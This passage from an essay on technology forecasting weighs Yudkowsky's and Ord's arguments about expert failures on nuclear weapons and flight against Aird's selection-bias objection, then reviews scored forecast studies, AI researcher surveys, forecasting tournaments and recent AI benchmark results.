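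The wider history supports Yudkowsky's argument about expert judgment better than his argument about public awareness. He writes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. But Badash and colleagues show that American newspapers discussed uranium bombs openly in early 1939, and that physicists at a meeting that April argued in front of reporters about whether such a bomb was practical. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought it was not, because it would take "the entire efforts of a country". Most nuclear physicists assumed that any weapon would be a task for the next generation. People noticed the signs, but the experts could not agree on what they meant.

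### When "fifty years" is always the right answer

Suppose that a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and that the chance never changes. Mathematicians call this a memoryless process, because the chance of success next year is the same however long people have already waited. It is like rolling a fifty-sided die once a year until a one comes up. The expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.02, or fifty years, and the chance of success within *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

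- within 2 years, about 4%
- within 10 years, about 18%
- within 50 years, about 64%

A forecaster who understood this process perfectly would always give an expected wait of fifty years, even in the year before the technology arrived. People could later quote that last answer as an absurd mistake, though nobody could have given a better one. So if Wilbur's "fifty years" was a point estimate, flight two years later does not refute it, because there was a 4% chance of flight arriving that soon.

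The same forecaster could not, however, honestly give "not for fifty years" as a lower bound, because that statement has a 64% chance of being wrong. To be 95% sure of it, a forecaster must believe the yearly chance is about 0.1%, which leaves about one chance in 500 of an arrival in the first two years. An arrival that early therefore does refute a confident lower bound.

The example supports Yudkowsky on one point. He suspects that the best forecasters of the past said something like "could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether the technology was near or far off, and in this example that is what they should say. No sign comes before the technology arrives. If preparations take ten years, it is therefore a mistake to wait for a sign before starting them, even when the expected wait for the technology is fifty years. Someone who starts today still has an 18% chance of being too late.

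But the example also exposes a gap in his argument. The forecaster's state of mind is the same two years before success as fifty years before, just as Yudkowsky says, yet the forecast is still informative. If the yearly chance were 20% instead of 2%, the forecaster would say "five years", and the chance of success within two years would be 36% instead of 4%. This depends on experts being able to tell a field with a 2% chance from one with a 20% chance. Yudkowsky doubts that they can, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

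The real process of invention is not memoryless either. The Wrights' chances of success rose sharply when they built the wind tunnel, and better engines had been raising everyone's chances for years.

### Four failures out of how many?

Aird's main objection would hold even if Yudkowsky and Ord told every story accurately. He counts four cases: Rutherford, Fermi, nuclear engineering in general, and the Wrights. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Ord either went looking for failed forecasts or already knew of some and used the ones that fitted. Either method would produce selection bias, because the examples were chosen to fit the point and not at random. He argues that someone searching would find four such cases almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1%.

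Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that experts have made 1,000 forecasts about technology, and that a determined search finds every failure.

| Share of forecasts that fail | Chance that a search finds at least four failures | Chance that four forecasts drawn at random all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 6% |
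| 99% | nearly 100% | 96% |

If 1% of the forecasts fail, there are about ten failures, and the search will almost certainly find four. It is only slightly more likely to find four if 99% fail, so finding them is almost no evidence about which kind of expert we have. If four forecasts drawn at random all failed, that would be decisive evidence of bad forecasters, because the result is nearly a hundred million times as likely with them as with good ones.

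Aird adds that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all draw on the same small set of cases. He thinks the three writers probably got these cases from each other, but the overlap could also mean that clear examples are hard to find.

The first reply is in the top row of the table. If only one forecast in a thousand fails, even a thorough search has a 2% chance of finding four failures. Hand-picked cases can therefore be strong evidence against the belief that experts are almost never wrong. Aird grants this, and says that many people may hold that belief without noticing. But the 2% depends on the invented total. With 10,000 forecasts, there would again be about ten failures to find.

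Kokotajlo replied differently in the comments on *Failures in technology forecasting?*, arguing that hand-picked cases are more useful when the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons both took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did. If both belong in the top 20, as he thinks they might, the figure is at least 10%. This seems to be the best of the replies, because AGI would clearly belong in the set and picking the most surprising cases cannot make a minimum too high. Its weakness is that the count depends on how much warning there can be before a technology no longer counts as a surprise. Chanute had hopes for flight in 1901, and newspapers were writing about atomic bombs in 1939. Kokotajlo also admits he has no principled way to judge importance.

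Another commenter defended citing Fermi's "remote possibility", arguing that a forecast fails if it misleads the people who hear it, whatever its author privately believed. The commenter mentioned the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said the debate would look very different if everyone knew that such remarks meant "about ten percent". Aird agreed that this matters, but pointed out that misleading phrases and bad estimates have different remedies. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, does much to fix a misleading phrase. If the underlying estimate is bad, a number may make things worse by giving people something precise and wrong to rely on.

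### Which conclusion survives

Ord's argument survives selection bias because he needs only enough cases to show that experts' confidence does not make the chance of an early arrival negligible. He could even drop Wilbur's remark, which may not have been a serious forecast, because Szilard's withdrawn patent is a better-documented example of the same kind of misjudgement.

Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds for much the same reason. People who wait for the experts to agree are relying on something that did not happen in 1939, and some governments did not wait. George Thomson, a physicist in London, gave a uranium power source about an even chance and thought a uranium bomb much less likely, but he still thought that someone had to look into it. On 26 April, four days after French physicists published their count of the neutrons from fission, a British minister asked officials to obtain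 all the Belgian uranium they could.

His stronger claim, that a confident long timeline is very weak evidence about when a technology will come, does not follow from these stories. To test it, we would need to know how often experts say "decades" when a technology is near and how often they say it when it is far away. We can't estimate either rate from four failures chosen after the fact. The claim may still be true of AGI, but the evidence for it has to come from forecasts that somebody collected without knowing how they would turn out.

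Ord's conclusion also doesn't establish how much to prepare, because that depends on how likely an early arrival is. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a sufficiently remote danger isn't worth thinking about. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He recommends extra work on the possibility that it comes soon, when we will be least prepared, but also projects that take many years to produce results, such as founding a research field. Those long projects make sense only if the people who say "decades" may well be right.

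## How well experts forecast technology, including AI

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, complained that people who think long-range forecasting works pick out a few old forecasts that now look prescient, while people who think it can't work pick out a few that failed badly. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he looked for large collections of scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead.

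He found a few, but learned little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score could just mean that the forecaster had predicted easy things. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check the results.

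### What the scored forecasts show

Muehlhauser commissioned one of the studies. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as successful if the gap between the event and the predicted date was no more than 30% of the time from the forecast to that date. By that rule, a point estimate of fifty years made in 1901 would have succeeded if people had first flown between 1936 and 1966.

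About 35% of the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of the 128 about technology. Forecasters were as likely to predict too early a date as too late a date. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, succeeding 48% of the time, while those that relied on expert judgement succeeded only 16% of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and some were odd. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because it treats every forecast as a guess at when something will first happen.

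For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76. They contrast this with *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), in which only 14% of the forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded.

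Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues used the 30% rule, so a technology that arrived far earlier than predicted counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so an early arrival counted as a success. Their method therefore can't detect a mistake like Wilbur's. They also admit that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted.

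In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) compared the "breakthrough technologies" picked by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* with the technologies that went on to sell well. Only four of the magazine's picks had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies it had not picked passed that mark, three of them with sales above $100 billion. Sales depend on much more than when a technology arrives, but the result suggests that a list of predictions can look respectable and still leave out most of the technologies that matter.

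Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than most. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a 1967 list of 100 innovations that its compilers thought "very likely" before the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, which is poor calibration for "very likely", but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average scores of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributes the gap to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

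Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Like Mullins, they found no general tendency to predict dates that were too late. This counts against the idea that experts habitually overestimate the wait, but it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's stronger claim. To settle it, a study would have to start with technologies that arrived and look up what experts had said shortly before, but these studies mostly start with the forecasts.

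### Abrupt progress and surprise

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did start with technologies, though it measured progress rather than opinion. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covered 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record had come. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it had made a century of progress in that time, a jump of 95 years.

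Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature

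Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but this is an upper bound, because the researchers chose cases that looked likely to be abrupt. The result also depends on what they measured. For example, they found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

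Experts may also foresee a break in a trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, points out that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump in speed. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the speed record had to jump once rockets had the range.

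The history of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, shows that the advance that most surprises experts may not be the largest. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A material found in 1986 that worked at around that temperature astonished them and won its discoverers a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A similar material found in 1987 was 140 years ahead, but by then physicists already knew where to look.

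Flight follows the same pattern. The *Wright Flyer* could fly at about 30 miles an hour, so even if it had had the range to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships' speeds. The big jump came in 1919, when Alcock and Brown crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. By then several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize for flying across the Atlantic.

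### Forecasts that came true too late, or not at all

Leading AI experts have also been wrong by decades in the opposite direction from Wilbur, expecting breakthroughs too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

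In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. It also marks as misses three predictions about 2025 by heads of AI companies. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei said it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. But the site logs what it calls the loudest predictions, and bold claims probably get more attention than sober ones.

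### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys avoid this problem by asking many researchers the same question. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The best-known survey is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), whose results Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. It asked some machine learning researchers, chosen at random, when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of machines reaching the task milestone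 within 44 years and the occupation milestone within 121.

The gap appeared again in two later surveys. The table shows the year by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of each event.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Yudkowsky thinks this is what happens when people have to estimate something they can't estimate and have a sense of which answer sounds respectable. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, considers several less dismissive explanations:

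- "Task" may suggest something narrow and well defined, or something mental, while many occupations also need a skilled pair of hands.
- The people asked about occupations first had to date the automation of particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which they expected to take longer than almost any of the sample tasks in the other version.
- They may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them not to.
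- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The essayist thinks the word "task" is the most likely explanation, but finds none of the explanations fully satisfactory. Another result is harder to explain by the meaning of words. Researchers asked for the probability of an event by a given year put it about twenty years later than those asked for the year when it would reach a given probability. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that few respondents were working from a consistent model.

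The answers still contain some information. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, so they did not regard 2047 as the earliest possible date.

### Forecasting tournaments

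In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the chances they gave to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

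| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, so they may be closer to one surprise than four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to Fermi's ten percent for a chain reaction.

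The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So a general tendency to expect slow technological progress does not explain their mistake about AI. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

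The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons. Some of their forecasts have still been too low. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, although the set changes over time and later problems could be harder.

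In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts, but by the spring of 2026 they expected faster progress on at least one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

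Forecasts have been better over shorter periods, at least among people who already expected fast progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was mostly right for tests related to AI research. Half of the forecasters expected machines to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

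Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company heads slightly faster. Most of what the company heads predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. This is consistent with the misses on the AI Forecast Ledger, since a prediction can miss its deadline and still be closer to the truth than the consensus.

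Even Kokotajlo, who argued that engine trends could have predicted the decade of flight, had to bring his AI dates forward. He had given an even chance that before 2029 AI would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which he co-wrote, reports that all the forecasters expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They changed their minds after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

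### Predicting a trend and predicting a date

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend with a score of 174, against a previous record of 169. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, so someone who had extended the trend would probably have been wrong by months rather than decades.

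Predicting when AI will be able to do a particular task is much harder, because that also depends on how high a score the task requires. Chanute had the same difficulty with engines.

Forecasters can't extrapolate from past scores when a test is new. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reported scores of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so its 70.3% is the better comparison with the March scores.

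The two forecasts that Yudkowsky got from his panel in 2017 each named an achievement that would take more than two years, and both seem to have held. By then, no robot could reliably empty a dishwasher, and nobody had reached 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas. The panel deserves credit for this, despite its hesitation. But language models reached about 90% on the schemas later in 2019, so a three-year version of that forecast would have been wrong.

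In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023 when AI would be able to solve such a problem. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* reports that this was the only one of 39 sample tasks that the researchers expected to come later than machines that beat people at every task. That implies a date of 2047 or later, at least 24 years away, but the proof came three years after the survey. This failed forecast is much better documented than Wilbur's, though it covers only one of the 39 tasks and stands out now because the proof came early.

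At least one insider had expected something similar. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". He seems to have meant a different problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Forecasters who thought AI would soon solve a Millennium problem often treated his statement as strong evidence, while doubters mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. The doubters had some reason to, since company heads had made three of the four predictions that the AI Forecast Ledger marks as misses.
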